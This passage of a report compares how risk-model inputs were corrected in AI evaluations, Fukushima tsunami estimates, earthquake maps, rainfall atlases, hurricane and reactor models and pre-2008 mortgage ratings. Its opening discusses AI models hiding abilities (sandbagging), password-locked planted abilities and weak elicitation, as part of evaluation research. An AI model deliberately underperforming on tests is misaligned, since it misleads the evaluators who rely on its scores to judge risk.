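Relying on fine-tuning to reveal hidden abilities assumes that real ones are as easy to uncover as planted ones, which nobody knows. A model that hides an ability on its own might resist fine-tuning more or less than one that researchers trained to show the ability only when given a password. Fine-tuning also requires good examples of the task and deeper access to the model than many outside testers have. Too many examples could teach the model the skill instead of revealing it, and the testers would then overstate the original model's ability.

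Planted abilities help testers find weak elicitation and estimate their chances of catching sandbagging. They don't help detect old scores or missing incident reports.

### Comparing past forecasts with outcomes

An assessor who has kept experts' earlier forecasts can check their estimates by comparing those forecasts with the outcomes to see whether they tended to be too low. If experts gave 20 ranges, each meant to have an 80% chance of containing the true value, about 16 should have contained it. If only 10 did, the ranges were probably too narrow, since well-calibrated experts would do that badly less than 1% of the time if the forecasts were independent. If the outcome was above the range in 9 of the 10 misses, the experts also tended to guess too low.

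Forecasters underestimated AI on the virology test and overestimated it in the wet-lab trial, so the outcomes described earlier don't support correcting all forecasts in the same direction. Forecasts from the same period may also be wrong for the same reason. If one unexpected model causes 20 misses, they are closer to one observation than to 20 independent ones.

Banks can check their forecasts against actual losses, but the catastrophes that AI risk models cover have not happened. Jackson and colleagues report that even for ordinary cyberattacks, damage estimates vary widely between sources. A forecast that is far too low can look too high when compared with an understated figure. For example, an analyst might forecast losses of $40 million when true losses are $100 million and the official figure is $30 million.

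Jackson and colleagues suggest testing parts of a risk model instead. For example, a trial can measure how much novice hackers benefit from access to an AI system, and the assessor can compare the result with the model's existing value before updating the model. The order matters because a model that already contains the trial's result will match it.

### What a report has to contain

Most of these checks depend on details that only the testers know. OpenAI's playbook recommends that outside evaluators report which claim the test is meant to support, what the tasks involve, and which model, settings, tools and safeguards they tested. Evaluators should also give the budget, the number of attempts, the elicitation methods and the results of checks for cheating, refusals and leaked answers. If scores are still rising at the largest feasible budget, the report should call the result a lower bound.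 In AISI's simulated network attacks, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance had not levelled off.

An assessor could fill in most of the register with these details, but they are harder to find in some of the companies' own reports. Stein-Perlman complained in 2025 that AI companies rarely explained why their results showed that a model was safe. OpenAI's o3 matched or clearly beat human experts on three of four biology tests, and OpenAI described the fourth as close to saturation. It still concluded that o3 was below its "High" threshold, without saying which results would have led to a different conclusion. In November 2026, thezvi made a similar complaint about Anthropic's biology tests for Mythos 5.2.

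The complaint doesn't apply equally to every report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* raised no issues with how Anthropic presented the available evidence in its February 2026 risk report, but it called for better staff surveys on AI use, with larger samples and more detailed answer options.

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026) covers tests of how a model behaves rather than what it can do. Anthropic writes that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". Such tests supply risk models with inputs such as the share of harmful requests that get past an AI model's safeguards.

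According to Business Standard, Anthropic recommends testing whole conversations and failing the model if any response is inappropriate, because users can extract harmful information gradually. If a model has a 5% chance of complying with each of five independent harmful requests, a test with one request will measure a 5% failure rate, but the chance of at least one failure in five requests is 23%. Anthropic also wants developers to count unnecessary refusals. A model that refuses every question about suicide gets a perfect refusal score, even if it fails to direct someone in crisis to help.

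Many developers use AI models to grade responses, and these graders can miss harmful content. If 10% of responses are harmful and the grader catches 60% of those, the reported rate will be 6%, which is an understated input. Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, reports that Anthropic therefore recommends checking AI graders against human experts, along with stating the statistical uncertainty and documenting the test settings. In separate guidance, Anthropic suggests considering a grader other than the model being tested and reading a sample of the transcripts by hand.

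Reviewers who see only a company's report, even the internal version, can find gaps in its argument but are unlikely to find a test run that the company left out. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is an outside review based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but it made no redactions and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

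Broader access could help evaluators find omitted runs and unreported incidents by letting them search internal records. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive "employee-like access" and would publish its risk assessments. The arrangement is voluntary, however, and NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a lopsided balance of power between evaluators and AI companies, with no uniform rules and potential conflicts of interest.

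## How natural hazard and nuclear safety models were corrected

Modellers of earthquakes, floods, hurricanes and reactor accidents have used inputs that turned out to be too low. Sometimes the true value, or something close to it, later became known, so researchers can see what went wrong and whether the correction helped.

### Tsunami heights at Fukushima

The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) received permits for the six reactors of its Fukushima Daiichi plant between 1966 and 1972. It had to assume a maximum tsunami height, which engineers at the time usually took from records of past tsunamis. TEPCO used the tsunami that followed the 1960 earthquake in Chile. The US National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014) lists this estimate and the later ones in metres above a reference level at a nearby port.

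| Year | Basis of the estimate | Height of the wave | Height reached on land |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966–72 | Chilean tsunami of 1960 | 3.1 | – |
| 2002 | New method of the Japan Society of Civil Engineers | 5.7 | – |
| 2007 | Disaster plans of two prefectures | 4.7–5.0 | – |
| 2008 | TEPCO trial: large earthquake anywhere along the Japan Trench | 8.4–10.2 | 13.7–15.7 |
| 2008 | TEPCO trial: repeat of the Jogan tsunami of 869 | 8.7–9.2 | – |
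| 2009 | The 2002 method with new seabed and tide data | 6.1 | – |
| **2011** | **Actual tsunami** | **about 13** | **15.5** |

A TEPCO diagram shows the ground around reactors 1 to 4 at a height of 10 metres. A wave of 5.7 or 6.1 metres would leave the reactor buildings dry, but water reaching 15.7 metres would surround them to a depth of almost 6 metres.

The official estimates were too low mainly because they relied on a short record. The 2002 method used computers to simulate variations of known earthquakes, but TEPCO's staff knew of no large earthquake off Fukushima to vary. They had some evidence of the Jogan tsunami, which struck the coast further north in 869. A 2001 study of its deposits suggested that such tsunamis might recur every 800 to 1,100 years.

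If an event happens on average once in *T* years and at random, the chance of at least one in *t* years is

*p* = 1 − e^(−*t*/*T*)

A tsunami that happens on average once in 1,000 years has a 67% chance of being absent from a complete 400-year record. Its absence was therefore weak evidence that none would come. The chance of one during a reactor's 40 years of operation is about 4%, which is high for an event that can destroy the plant.

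TEPCO had the better tsunami estimate three years before the accident. In 2002 a government research body had concluded that a magnitude 8.2 earthquake could occur anywhere along the Japan Trench, off the country's east coast. In 2008 TEPCO calculated that the tsunami from such an earthquake could reach 15.7 metres at Fukushima, almost exactly the height the water reached in 2011.

TEPCO did not act on the result. Its staff later told the National Research Council that there was no record of earthquakes of about magnitude 8 off Fukushima, that neither the engineering society nor the government assumed a large tsunami source there, and that the source of the Jogan tsunami was still unknown. TEPCO asked the engineering society for a review that would take about three years. Meanwhile, it kept using the society's existing method, which gave a tsunami height of 6.1 metres, and raised some pumps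 accordingly.

These were real scientific doubts, but they also applied to the low figure, because nobody had shown that 6.1 metres was the maximum. The council found TEPCO's lack of urgency puzzling, because the company had acted on the smaller revisions and on new information about earthquakes.

The regulator did not press TEPCO to act. According to a chronology in Nuclear Engineering International, it reviewed TEPCO's interim safety report in July 2009 and made the response depend on further study of the Jogan tsunami. TEPCO surveyed sediments from November 2009 to March 2010 and reported in January 2011 that it had found no Jogan deposits in the south of the prefecture. The head of the regulator's earthquake safety section first saw the 2008 estimates on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami. Okuyama (2026) writes in *TEPCO and its governance* that criminal investigations and trials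 later revealed how TEPCO's management had put off tsunami measures.

The National Research Council mentions cheaper ways to act on the high estimate than building a huge sea wall, such as sealing entrances, moving generators and batteries higher up and keeping spare equipment on higher ground. It cautions that these steps might not have saved the plant, but they could have reduced the damage and given the operators more time. *The Fukushima accident was preventable* (Synolakis and Kanoğlu, 2015) is more confident, and points to the Onagawa plant, which survived a tsunami of about the same height. Onagawa was closer to the earthquake, but it stood 14.8 metres above the reference level and the water there reached 13 metres.

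### Hazard re-evaluations after 2011

The National Research Council's main lesson was that operators and regulators must look for new information about hazards, put it into their risk assessments and act on it in time. Some countries had already done this after smaller events. *Why Fukushima was preventable* notes that European countries strengthened their plants considerably after a 1999 flood at a French plant.

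Japan replaced its regulator and in 2013 introduced stricter standards that also apply to existing reactors. Several utilities then raised the tsunami heights for their plants. The standards did not cover reactors awaiting decommissioning, including the wrecked ones at Fukushima Daiichi. *TEPCO doubles tsunami height in damage estimate for Fukushima plant* reports that TEPCO raised its estimate for the site to 26.3 metres only after the new regulator demanded a revision. The exemption made sense for licensing power production, but it had left an old estimate in use at a site full of damaged buildings and contaminated water.

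In March 2012, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission required all nuclear plant operators to re-evaluate their earthquake and flood hazards with current methods. At most sites, at least one kind of flood turned out to be worse than the plant was designed for. In January 2019, the commission voted 3 to 2 for a final rule that did not require every plant to protect its emergency equipment against the re-evaluated hazards. The commission instead dealt with those hazards plant by plant.

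The re-evaluations replaced old inputs. It is less clear how much safer they made the plants, because that depends on what each operator changed, and no similar disaster has tested the changes.

### The magnitude limit in earthquake hazard maps

An earthquake hazard map shows how strongly the ground is likely to shake in each place over a given period. Engineers use these maps for building codes. Seismologists make them by estimating where earthquakes will occur, how often, how large they can be and how shaking weakens with distance.

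Japan's seismic hazard mapmakers gave a 99% probability to a magnitude 7.5 earthquake off Miyagi, north of Fukushima, within 30 years. They divided the Japan Trench into segments and assumed that these would not break together, so the largest earthquake they considered possible there was about magnitude 8. In March 2011 five segments broke at once, causing a magnitude 9 earthquake that released about 150 times as much energy as the expected one. For some areas, they had estimated in the 2010 map that the chance of shaking that strong was less than 0.1% in 30 years.

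*Why earthquake hazard maps often fail and what to do about it* (Stein, Geller and Liu, 2012) attributes the magnitude limit to a short earthquake record. Magnitude 9 earthquakes occur less than once a decade worldwide, and seismologists have been able to measure them reliably only since about 1950. In 1980, two researchers compared the largest known earthquakes at trenches where one plate sinks beneath another. They found that magnitude 9 earthquakes had occurred only where the sinking plate was young and moving quickly. The plate off Japan is old, so the pattern seemed to rule out an earthquake of that size there, but it was an accident of the small sample. In 2004, a magnitude 9.3 earthquake struck off Sumatra, where the predicted maximum was about 8. By 2007, several studies had concluded that many or all such trenches could produce a magnitude 9 earthquake.

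The limit was therefore a lower bound that mapmakers treated as a maximum. It was also outdated after 2004, but the Japanese map still did not reflect the new findings in 2010.

Some of the older magnitudes may also have been too low because of the measuring scale. According to the National Research Council, a scale based on surface waves begins to saturate at about magnitude 8, so it understates larger earthquakes. One seismologist used it for the 2011 earthquake and got 8.2, although modern methods give 9.0 to 9.1. A difference of 0.8 corresponds to about 16 times as much energy. A catalogue of old earthquakes can therefore contain values that were limited by the scale but look like ordinary measurements, much as an AI model's measured time horizon can be limited by a test with no long tasks.

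Other maps failed for similar reasons. The map of Haiti relied on recent earthquakes and showed low hazard on the fault that broke in 2010. Using the longer history of the region's faults and satellite measurements of ground movement would have produced a much higher hazard estimate. Stein and colleagues asked mapmakers to state their uncertainty and to test each map against simple alternatives, such as a map with the same hazard everywhere. They did not ask mapmakers to raise hazard estimates everywhere, since strengthening buildings against shaking that never comes takes money from other uses.

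### Can one earthquake refute a map?

In 2011, Geller called for Japan to discard its seismic hazard map and the methods behind it. Hanks, Beroza and Toda (2012) replied in *Have recent earthquakes exposed flaws in or misunderstandings of probabilistic seismic hazard* that critics had misunderstood such maps, confusing the maps' probabilities of shaking with observations of where earthquakes occur.

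An earthquake hazard map can be right and still look badly wrong in a particular place. If a country had 1,000 independent areas, each with a 0.1% chance of very strong shaking in 30 years, the chance of such shaking in at least one of them would be 63%. Real areas are not independent, because one large earthquake shakes many of them, but it would still be unfair to pick out an area after it shook and call the map a failure.

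Vanneste, Stein and colleagues (2018), in *Insights into earthquake hazard map performance from shaking history simulations*, measured how far shaking can differ from a correct hazard map by chance. They invented a region, mapped its hazard using exactly the right inputs, and simulated 10,000 histories of shaking. The map showed the shaking expected once in 500 years, so about 10% of places should have had stronger shaking within 50 years. The average across the histories was 10%, but in a quiet region individual histories ranged from almost none of the places to about 90%.

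With so much scatter, 50 years of observations can hardly show that a map is wrong. In the quiet region, a map that underestimated the hazard by as much as 93% would still have passed the test at the usual confidence level. In an active region, the test could detect an underestimate of more than about 20% or an overestimate of more than about 30%, and Vanneste and colleagues think even this is optimistic.

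The defence is right about the limits of a single event, but by the same reasoning, a good record over a few decades is weak support for a hazard map. In Japan, the critics also had evidence besides the earthquake there. The Sumatra earthquake had already removed the basis for the assumption about maximum magnitude, and anyone could have found this out before the disaster in Japan.

Critics also cited worldwide comparisons in which large earthquakes often shook the ground harder than the maps showed. Stein and colleagues admit that these comparisons are biased against the maps, because they include only places where a large earthquake happened.

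### A test that seemed to show the opposite

Historical accounts of damage go back much further than seismometers. *Why do seismic hazard models worldwide appear to overpredict historical intensity observations?* (Salditch, Gallahue and colleagues, 2024) used these accounts to check hazard maps from five countries against centuries of shaking. The paper used the formula above to calculate the share of places where shaking should have exceeded the map's value. For California, 162 years of observations and a map with a 475-year return period give 1 − e^(−162/475), or 29%.

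| Region | Period of the map, in years | Years of observations | Predicted share of places | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 475 | 162 | 29% | 6% |
| Japan | 475 | 510 | 66% | 27% |
| Nepal | 475 | 379 | 55% | 7% |
| France | 475 | 507 | 66% | 34% |
| Italy | 2,500 | 1,008 | 33% | 3% |

All five maps seemed to predict too much shaking. Someone who took these results at face value would have lowered the values in building codes.

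The main fault was in how hazard maps were compared with historical records. The maps give physical quantities such as acceleration, while the records describe effects on people and buildings. Researchers convert the physical quantities into intensities with equations that work well for average shaking but overestimate the intensity of the unusually strong shaking that matters in hazard maps. Correcting this in California removed 40% to 70% of the gap between the maps and the records. Salditch and colleagues expect better equations to help elsewhere, but they have not shown this for every country. They also checked local geology, missing small earthquakes and the use of averages instead of medians, none of which explained much.

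Stein, one of the researchers, had expected serious problems with the maps when the project began. After the results, he said in Northwestern University's *Do earthquake hazard maps predict higher shaking than actually occurred?* (2024) that "it looks like there's no fundamental problem with them". A sound method can still produce a bad map if someone enters the wrong maximum magnitude, so this finding does not vindicate the old Japanese map.

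Others remain unconvinced, including Mulargia, Stark and Geller (2017), who argue in *Why is Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis (PSHA) still used?* that objective tests have never validated the method and that its assumptions conflict with what is known about earthquakes. *Testing three seismic hazard models for Italy via multi-site observations* later compared three Italian maps with about fifty years of measurements from 143 stations, which avoids the conversion problem. The maps tended to predict too many cases of moderate shaking. They were compatible with the data on rarer, stronger shaking, but there were so few strong events that this was an easy test to pass.

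Mapmakers have revised seismic hazard maps after large earthquakes. Japan's map now shows a higher hazard along the coast that the 2011 earthquake struck. It may take centuries to establish whether the new values are right, so for now the best way to check them is to examine the inputs.

### Rainfall records and the "100-year" storm

Engineers design drains, bridges and buildings for a storm with a 1% chance of occurring in any year, known as a 100-year storm. They use past measurements to estimate how much rain such a storm brings. The name is misleading, since the chance of at least one in 30 years is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or 26%.

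Most of Texas relied for decades on a national rainfall atlas from 1961. In 2018, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) replaced the atlas's Texas figures with those in a new edition, Atlas 14. According to KEDT's *Latest Precipitation Models Still Seem to Underestimate Risk* (2026), the estimates for important storms rose by 30% to 40% in the area west of San Antonio.

A change of that size in the amount of rain makes a much bigger difference to how often a given amount falls. Suppose that in one town the 10-year storm brings 150 mm, the 100-year storm 250 mm and the 1,000-year storm 350 mm, so that each extra 100 mm makes a storm ten times rarer. If all these amounts rise by 20%, the 10-year storm brings 180 mm and the 100-year storm 300 mm. The old design value of 250 mm now lies 70/120 of the way between them, and its average interval is

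10 × 10^(70/120) = 38 years

The same calculation for other increases gives:

| Increase in rainfall amounts | Average interval between storms of 250 mm or more | Chance of at least one in 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 years | 26% |
| 10% | 59 years | 40% |
| 20% | 38 years | 55% |
| 30% | 26 years | 68% |
| 40% | 19 years | 80% |

With an increase like the one west of San Antonio, storms would exceed the capacity of a drain built for this town's 100-year storm about once every 19 to 26 years. The exact figures depend on the invented rainfall amounts.

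The old Texas values were too low for two reasons that are difficult to separate. One is estimation error, which a longer record and better methods correct. Matthew Berg, a risk consultant, told KEDT that historical accounts of floods suggest the risk was always higher than the estimates. The other is climate change, because warmer air holds more moisture and produces heavier downpours. The state climatologist said that climate change was expected to raise the values, but that better measurements and modelling might explain part of the increase west of San Antonio.

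Traditional flood statistics assume that the climate varies around a constant average, an assumption hydrologists call stationarity. *Stationarity Is Dead* (Milly et al., *Science*, 2008) argued that climate change had made this unsuitable as the default assumption for water planning. A longer record is always better under stationarity, but if the climate is changing, the older half of the record may pull the estimate away from present conditions.

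A model that replaces the assumption of stationarity with a trend has more quantities to estimate, and a few decades of extreme storms may not be enough to estimate them well. Serinaldi and Kilsby (2015) replied in *Stationarity is undead* that the uncertainty in such models can be so large that a simpler stationary model is more useful for design. Their objection is a good reason not to fit a trend to a short local record without physical evidence for it, but a less persuasive reason to use a value from 1961.

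### The US rainfall atlas since 2018

The new Texas figures already look too low in some places. Four-day rainfall in Uvalde and Sabinal in July 2026 ranked as a 1,000-year event, as did the rain that flooded the Guadalupe River in 2025. If Texas had 100 areas with independent weather, at least one would have a 1,000-year storm in about 10% of years, and the chance of two such years in a row would be about 0.9%. The two storms are therefore fairly good evidence against the estimates, though weaker than their individual yearly chances of 0.1% might suggest. Berg expects the next edition to raise the values again.

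A single event can raise a record by a large amount. NASA's *Volunteer Measures Record Louisiana Rainfall* (2026) reports that a volunteer measured 29.06 inches of rain in less than 12 hours in June 2026. The state's record for a whole day has been 22.00 inches since 1962. If a NOAA committee confirms the measurement, the new record will be 32% higher.

Updates have also been slow and uneven. States and other users often pay for their own part of Atlas 14. The Water Environment Federation's *A look at the U.S. National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) Atlas* (2020) found five north-western states still using the 1961 estimates. NOAA began revising the figures for six East Coast states and the District of Columbia in July 2022. In August 2025, it expected to finish in the second quarter of the 2026 fiscal year if funds and staff allowed, according to its *Hydrometeorological Design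 Studies Center Progress Report* (2025). By December, NOAA had moved the expected completion date to the third quarter, and the work was still in progress in May 2026.

NOAA's planned remedy is Atlas 15, the first edition to cover the whole country and to account for a changing climate. As NOAA describes it, the first volume's estimates allow for trends in past measurements, and the second volume uses climate models to adjust those estimates for future decades. A drain built today may last 50 years, so its designers need both volumes.

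The Association of State Floodplain Managers' *After Brief Delay, NOAA’s Atlas 15 Project Moves Ahead* reported that the government paused the contracts for the atlas for about a month in 2025. The Daily Herald then reported that the second volume's future projections had been on hold for months because the Commerce Secretary had ordered a review. Slides by NOAA (2025) announced that the full release would contain only one volume, although a February 2026 copy of the agency's website still described both. As of July 2026, Atlas 14 was the latest official edition.

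Dams and nuclear plants need protection from rarer storms, so their designers use an estimate called probable maximum precipitation, which is meant to be the most rain that could fall. NOAA produced its main estimates between the 1960s and 1999, and many are still in use. In 2024 the National Academies report *Modernizing Probable Maximum Precipitation Estimation* recommended redefining the term as an amount with an extremely low yearly chance of being exceeded in a stated climate period. This wording makes clear that a larger storm is possible and that the estimate can go out of date, whereas the old definition encouraged engineers to treat the value as a physical limit.

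### Hurricane losses after Andrew and Katrina

Before 1992, American insurers mostly estimated future hurricane losses by averaging their own past losses over a few decades. This was misleading for southern Florida. No major hurricane had hit the area since 1965, so the loss record was too short to include a severe storm. Many more people had also moved to the coast since then, so past losses came from a time with fewer buildings there.

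Hurricane Andrew struck south of Miami in August 1992 and caused about $15 billion in insured losses, more than three times as much as any earlier hurricane. Several insurers failed. Insurers then widely adopted computer models that had existed since the 1980s but that few had relied on. These models simulate thousands of years of possible storms, including ones missing from the loss record, and calculate the damage each would do to the buildings that stand there now. They therefore address both understated and outdated inputs. In 1995 Florida set up an expert commission to review the models that insurers use to justify their prices.

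The new models needed far more data about each property, and those data became the next source of error. Hurricane Katrina caused roughly $40 billion in insured losses in 2005, and some insurers paid much more than their models had indicated. Part of the difference came from the levee failures in New Orleans and from storm surge, which the models handled poorly. Part also came from property records that listed outdated rebuilding costs or the wrong type of construction. In one often-cited example, insurers had entered floating casinos on the Mississippi coast as ordinary buildings on land.

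If an insurer's records give a house an outdated rebuilding cost of $200,000 and rebuilding it now costs $300,000, a storm that destroys 40% of it causes a loss of $120,000 instead of the modelled $80,000. If every house in the portfolio is undervalued by the same proportion, every simulated loss is a third too low, and simulating more storms would not reveal the error.

Modelling companies and rating agencies therefore began to assess how complete and accurate an insurer's property data were, and some gave the data a score. The score helps an insurer decide which records to check first, but it does not show whether the loss estimates are too high or too low. A complete record can still be wrong, and a building with no recorded construction type could be a weak wooden house or a strong concrete one.

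The industry also changed an input that may not have needed changing. In 2006 the modelling company RMS replaced the long-term average frequency of hurricanes with a higher forecast for the next five years, because the Atlantic had become more active. This raised modelled yearly losses by about 40% along the Gulf coast and in Florida. No major hurricane then reached the United States until August 2017.

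The five years without a major hurricane hitting the United States are only weak evidence that the forecast was an overcorrection. Major hurricanes have hit the country about 0.6 times a year on average. If that was still the true rate, the chance of none in five years was e^(−3), or 5%. If the true rate was a third higher, the chance was e^(−4), or 2%. Five such years were unlikely in either case, and only 2.7 times as likely at the old rate as at the higher one.

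### Regular updates of reactor risk studies

A reactor risk study, which engineers call a probabilistic risk assessment, lists the events that could start an accident and calculates the chance that the safety systems fail to stop it. It needs a failure rate for every important pump, valve and generator. A new plant has no history of its own, so its engineers start with rates from the whole industry and update them as the plant gains experience. In a simple version,

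updated failure rate = (earlier failures + new failures) / (earlier attempts + new attempts)

Suppose the industry data are given the same weight as 1 failure in 200 attempts to start an emergency generator, a rate of 0.5%. The plant then records 4 failures in 200 tests of its own, so the updated rate is 5 in 400, or 1.25%. The probability of an accident that requires two generators to fail independently rises from 0.0025% to about 0.016%, more than sixfold. If the plant had instead recorded no failures in its 200 tests, the failure rate would have fallen to 0.25%.

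The engineers have to judge how much weight to give the earlier data. If they count the industry experience as 10 failures in 2,000 attempts, which is the same rate, the plant's 4 failures raise the estimate only to 0.64%. With too much weight on the earlier data, they would be slow to recognise a bad generator, and with too little they would overreact to a few failures.

American rules require operators of newly licensed types of reactor to maintain their risk study and upgrade it every four years until the plant shuts down permanently. Each upgrade must cover the kinds of accident for which the regulator has by then accepted a standard method. Most American reactors have older licences that don't include this general requirement. Their operators keep the studies current largely because the regulator allows more flexible maintenance and testing when a good study supports it, so an outdated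 study can cost them money.

Updating is expensive mainly because specialists have to check what has changed in the plant, collect the failure records, recalculate thousands of accident sequences and have other experts review the result. A four-year interval limits this cost, but like any fixed schedule, it also needs triggers for earlier updates.

This system works well for equipment that engineers test often, but it is almost useless for rare events from outside the plant. Suppose a study assumes one huge tsunami in 1,000 years, and the plant operates for 40 years without one. The updated rate is 1 in 1,040 years, almost unchanged. If the true rate were 1 in 200 years, the plant would still have an 82% chance of seeing no such tsunami in those 40 years.

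Forty years of perfect records from the Fukushima plant would not have corrected the tsunami height assumed in its design. Sediments left by the 869 tsunami and the 2004 earthquake off Sumatra were much better evidence, but someone had to look beyond the plant's records to find it. Any calculation that multiplied the failure rates of separate generators as if they were independent was also invalid, because the same water flooded the generators, batteries and switchgear within minutes.

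## How financial and epidemic models were corrected

Modellers in finance and epidemiology also used inputs that were too low, but they found out much sooner than is possible with earthquake hazard maps, which may take centuries to check. A bank can check a forecast of its trading losses the next day, a health agency can compare early case counts with complete ones within weeks, and bad mortgages usually show up within a few years.

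### Mortgage ratings before 2008

In the years before the 2008 financial crisis, banks pooled thousands of home loans and sold investors claims on the borrowers' payments. They divided each pool into layers called tranches. The lowest tranche takes the first losses, and the senior tranche loses money only after those below it have lost everything. Rating agencies such as Standard & Poor's (S&P) graded the tranches, with AAA as the safest grade. Banks then pooled middling tranches, often rated BBB, from many of these mortgage securities and divided the new pool into tranches, creating a collateralized debt obligation (CDO). Most of a typical CDO received an AAA rating, even though it consisted largely of BBB securities.

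To rate a CDO, S&P had to estimate how likely the mortgage securities in it were to default. MacKenzie (2011), in *The Credit Crisis as a Problem in the Sociology of Knowledge*, compares the three-year default rates S&P assumed in June 2006 with the actual rates by July 2009. The actual rates are for American securities issued from 2005 to 2007 and backed by subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with weak credit).

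| Rating | Assumed default rate | Actual default rate | Actual ÷ assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | 0.008% | 0.10% | 13 |
| AA | 0.042% | 8.16% | 194 |
| A | 0.088% | 29.21% | 332 |
| BBB | 0.488% | 56.10% | 115 |

S&P expected about 1 in 200 of the BBB securities to default within three years, and more than half defaulted. The oldest securities had over four years to default, but the extra time can't explain a hundredfold difference.

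S&P's assumptions matched the available record. Mortgage securities had rarely defaulted, so S&P started from the default rates of corporate debt and scaled them to fit the limited data. *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, a US Senate subcommittee report, cites S&P's count that only 1.09% of the mortgage securities originally rated BBB had defaulted by 15 September 2007, after the crisis had begun.

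These inputs were outdated. The record was accurate, but it came mostly from years of rising house prices, when borrowers who couldn't pay could usually sell the house or refinance. The loans had also become riskier. MacKenzie considers it plausible but unproven that CDOs contributed to this. By 2005–06 they bought about 90% of new BBB tranches, displacing investors who had examined the loans more carefully.

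### How correlation affects the senior tranche

A senior tranche is safe only if the loans don't all fail together. Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2009), in *The Economics of Structured Finance*, illustrate this with two bonds that each pay $1 or, with a 10% chance, nothing. The junior tranche pays $1 only if both bonds pay. The senior tranche pays $1 unless both default. If *p* is the chance that each bond defaults and ρ is the correlation between the defaults, the chance that the senior tranche loses its dollar is

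*p*² + ρ × *p* × (1 − *p*)

The senior tranche's chance of losing its dollar is 1% if the defaults are independent, 3.7% if the correlation between them (ρ) is 0.3, 8.2% if it is 0.8 and 10% if the bonds always default together. Over the same range, the junior tranche's chance of losing its dollar falls from 19% to 10%. The expected loss on the whole pool is 20 cents in every case, so correlation affects only how that loss is divided between the tranches.

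If analysts have data only from good years, they can underestimate both the default rate and the correlation between defaults. Suppose a pool contains ten loans and the senior tranche loses money if at least four default. In nine years out of ten, each loan has a 5% chance of defaulting, independently of the others. In the tenth year, house prices fall and the chance rises to 55%. The average default rate is 10%, and the correlation between defaults is 0.25.

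| Assumption | Chance that the senior tranche loses money |
|---|---|
| 5% default rate, independent (good years only) | 0.1% |
| 10% default rate, independent | 1.3% |
| 5% in good years, 55% in bad years | 9.1% |

An analyst who studied only good years would underestimate the risk by a factor of almost 90. Correcting the average default rate would still leave the estimate too low by a factor of seven. More data from good years would not help, because defaults are independent in those years.

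S&P and Moody's, another large agency, assumed a correlation of about 0.3 between subprime mortgage securities. (Their measure is not directly comparable to ρ above.) This looked cautious, since a study of losses on mortgage pools from 1995 to 2002 had found an average correlation of 0.06. Around 2006, some specialists at one agency simulated the loans underlying the securities out of curiosity and got a correlation of about 0.8. They weren't responsible for rating these CDOs and knew that their method was simple, so they never wrote it up. One of MacKenzie's interviewees thought that assuming even 0.5 would have made CDOs of BBB securities unprofitable to create.

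The securities were so highly correlated because each one already contained loans from across the country. Most of the risk specific to individual loans had averaged out, leaving mainly the risks that all the loans shared, such as a national fall in house prices. The agencies treated the securities as fairly independent, and so counted the benefit of diversification twice. They avoided this mistake with CDOs made from pieces of corporate CDOs, where they merged all the underlying debts and rated the combined pool.

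Doing the same for mortgage CDOs would have required data on every loan and far more computing. It would also have required data from a period of falling prices, or at least an assumption about one, because combining loan records from good years does not show what happens in a bad one.

Researchers disagree about how much of the failure to blame on the models. The agencies earned fees from the companies whose securities they rated, which gave them a reason to be lenient. *Credit Rating Crisis* (2009) found that tranches with a single rating were more likely to be downgraded later, which suggests that some sellers shopped for the best rating. However, more than 80% of tranches had two or three ratings. Griffin and Tang analysed 916 CDOs in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* and found that the direct output of a rating agency's model was more accurate than the ratings the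 agency assigned, a problem that better inputs alone would not have fixed.

MacKenzie doubts that looser standards were the main cause. Adjusted for differences between the loans, the share of a typical subprime security rated below AAA fell from about 24% to 19% between 2005 and 2007, a small change compared with errors of 12 to over 300 times. Some of the banks that created CDOs also seem to have trusted the ratings. FCIC's *The CDO Machine*, a chapter of the report by the official US inquiry into the crisis, describes how Citigroup, Merrill Lynch and UBS believed their models, kept supposedly safe tranches and suffered some of the largest losses. But MacKenzie points out that these tranches were also hard to sell.

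### Comparing loss forecasts with losses

Banks forecast how much they could lose on their trading in a day. A common forecast is the 99% value at risk, the loss that a bank should exceed on only 1 day in 100. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank regulation, has banks compare these forecasts with the outcomes over 250 trading days, about a year. A day on which the loss exceeds the forecast is called an exception, and accurate forecasts should produce 2.5 exceptions on average.

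| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Capital multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 0–4 | 1.50 |
| Amber (also known as yellow) | 5–9 | 1.70–1.92 |
| Red | 10 or more | 2.00 |

In simplified terms, a bank multiplies its average risk measure by this number to get the capital it must hold against trading losses. If the measure is $100 million, the bank needs $150 million in the green zone, $176 million with six exceptions and $200 million in the red zone.

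Banks count exceptions twice, once with their actual trading results and once with the results they would have had if they had kept the previous day's positions. The Basel Committee uses the higher count, so a bank with three exceptions on one count and six on the other is in the amber zone.

The zones are a compromise, because 250 days is a small sample for an event that should happen once in 100 days. If a bank's forecasts are correct and its exceptions are independent, it has an 11% chance of five or more exceptions. If its losses exceed the forecast twice as often as they should, it has a 44% chance of staying in the green zone. The Basel Committee acknowledges that accurate models can land in the amber zone but considers inaccurate ones more likely to. The penalty therefore rises gradually and reaches its maximum in the red zone, where a correct model would land only about 3 times in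 10,000.

This check requires a forecast and an outcome for every trading day. It works well for ordinary losses but provides little information about the size of a loss that occurs once in 20 years.

### Calm data and stressed periods

A bank that bases its forecasts on the past year will underestimate its risk if that year was calm. Suppose its daily results follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of $4 million in calm markets and $12 million in a crisis. The 99% value at risk is 2.33 standard deviations, so it rises from $9.3 million to $28 million in a crisis.

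After a calm year, the bank enters a crisis with a forecast of $9.3 million. On the first day, the chance of a larger loss is 22% instead of 1%. After 25 crisis days, the other 225 days in its data are still calm, so the standard deviation it calculates is

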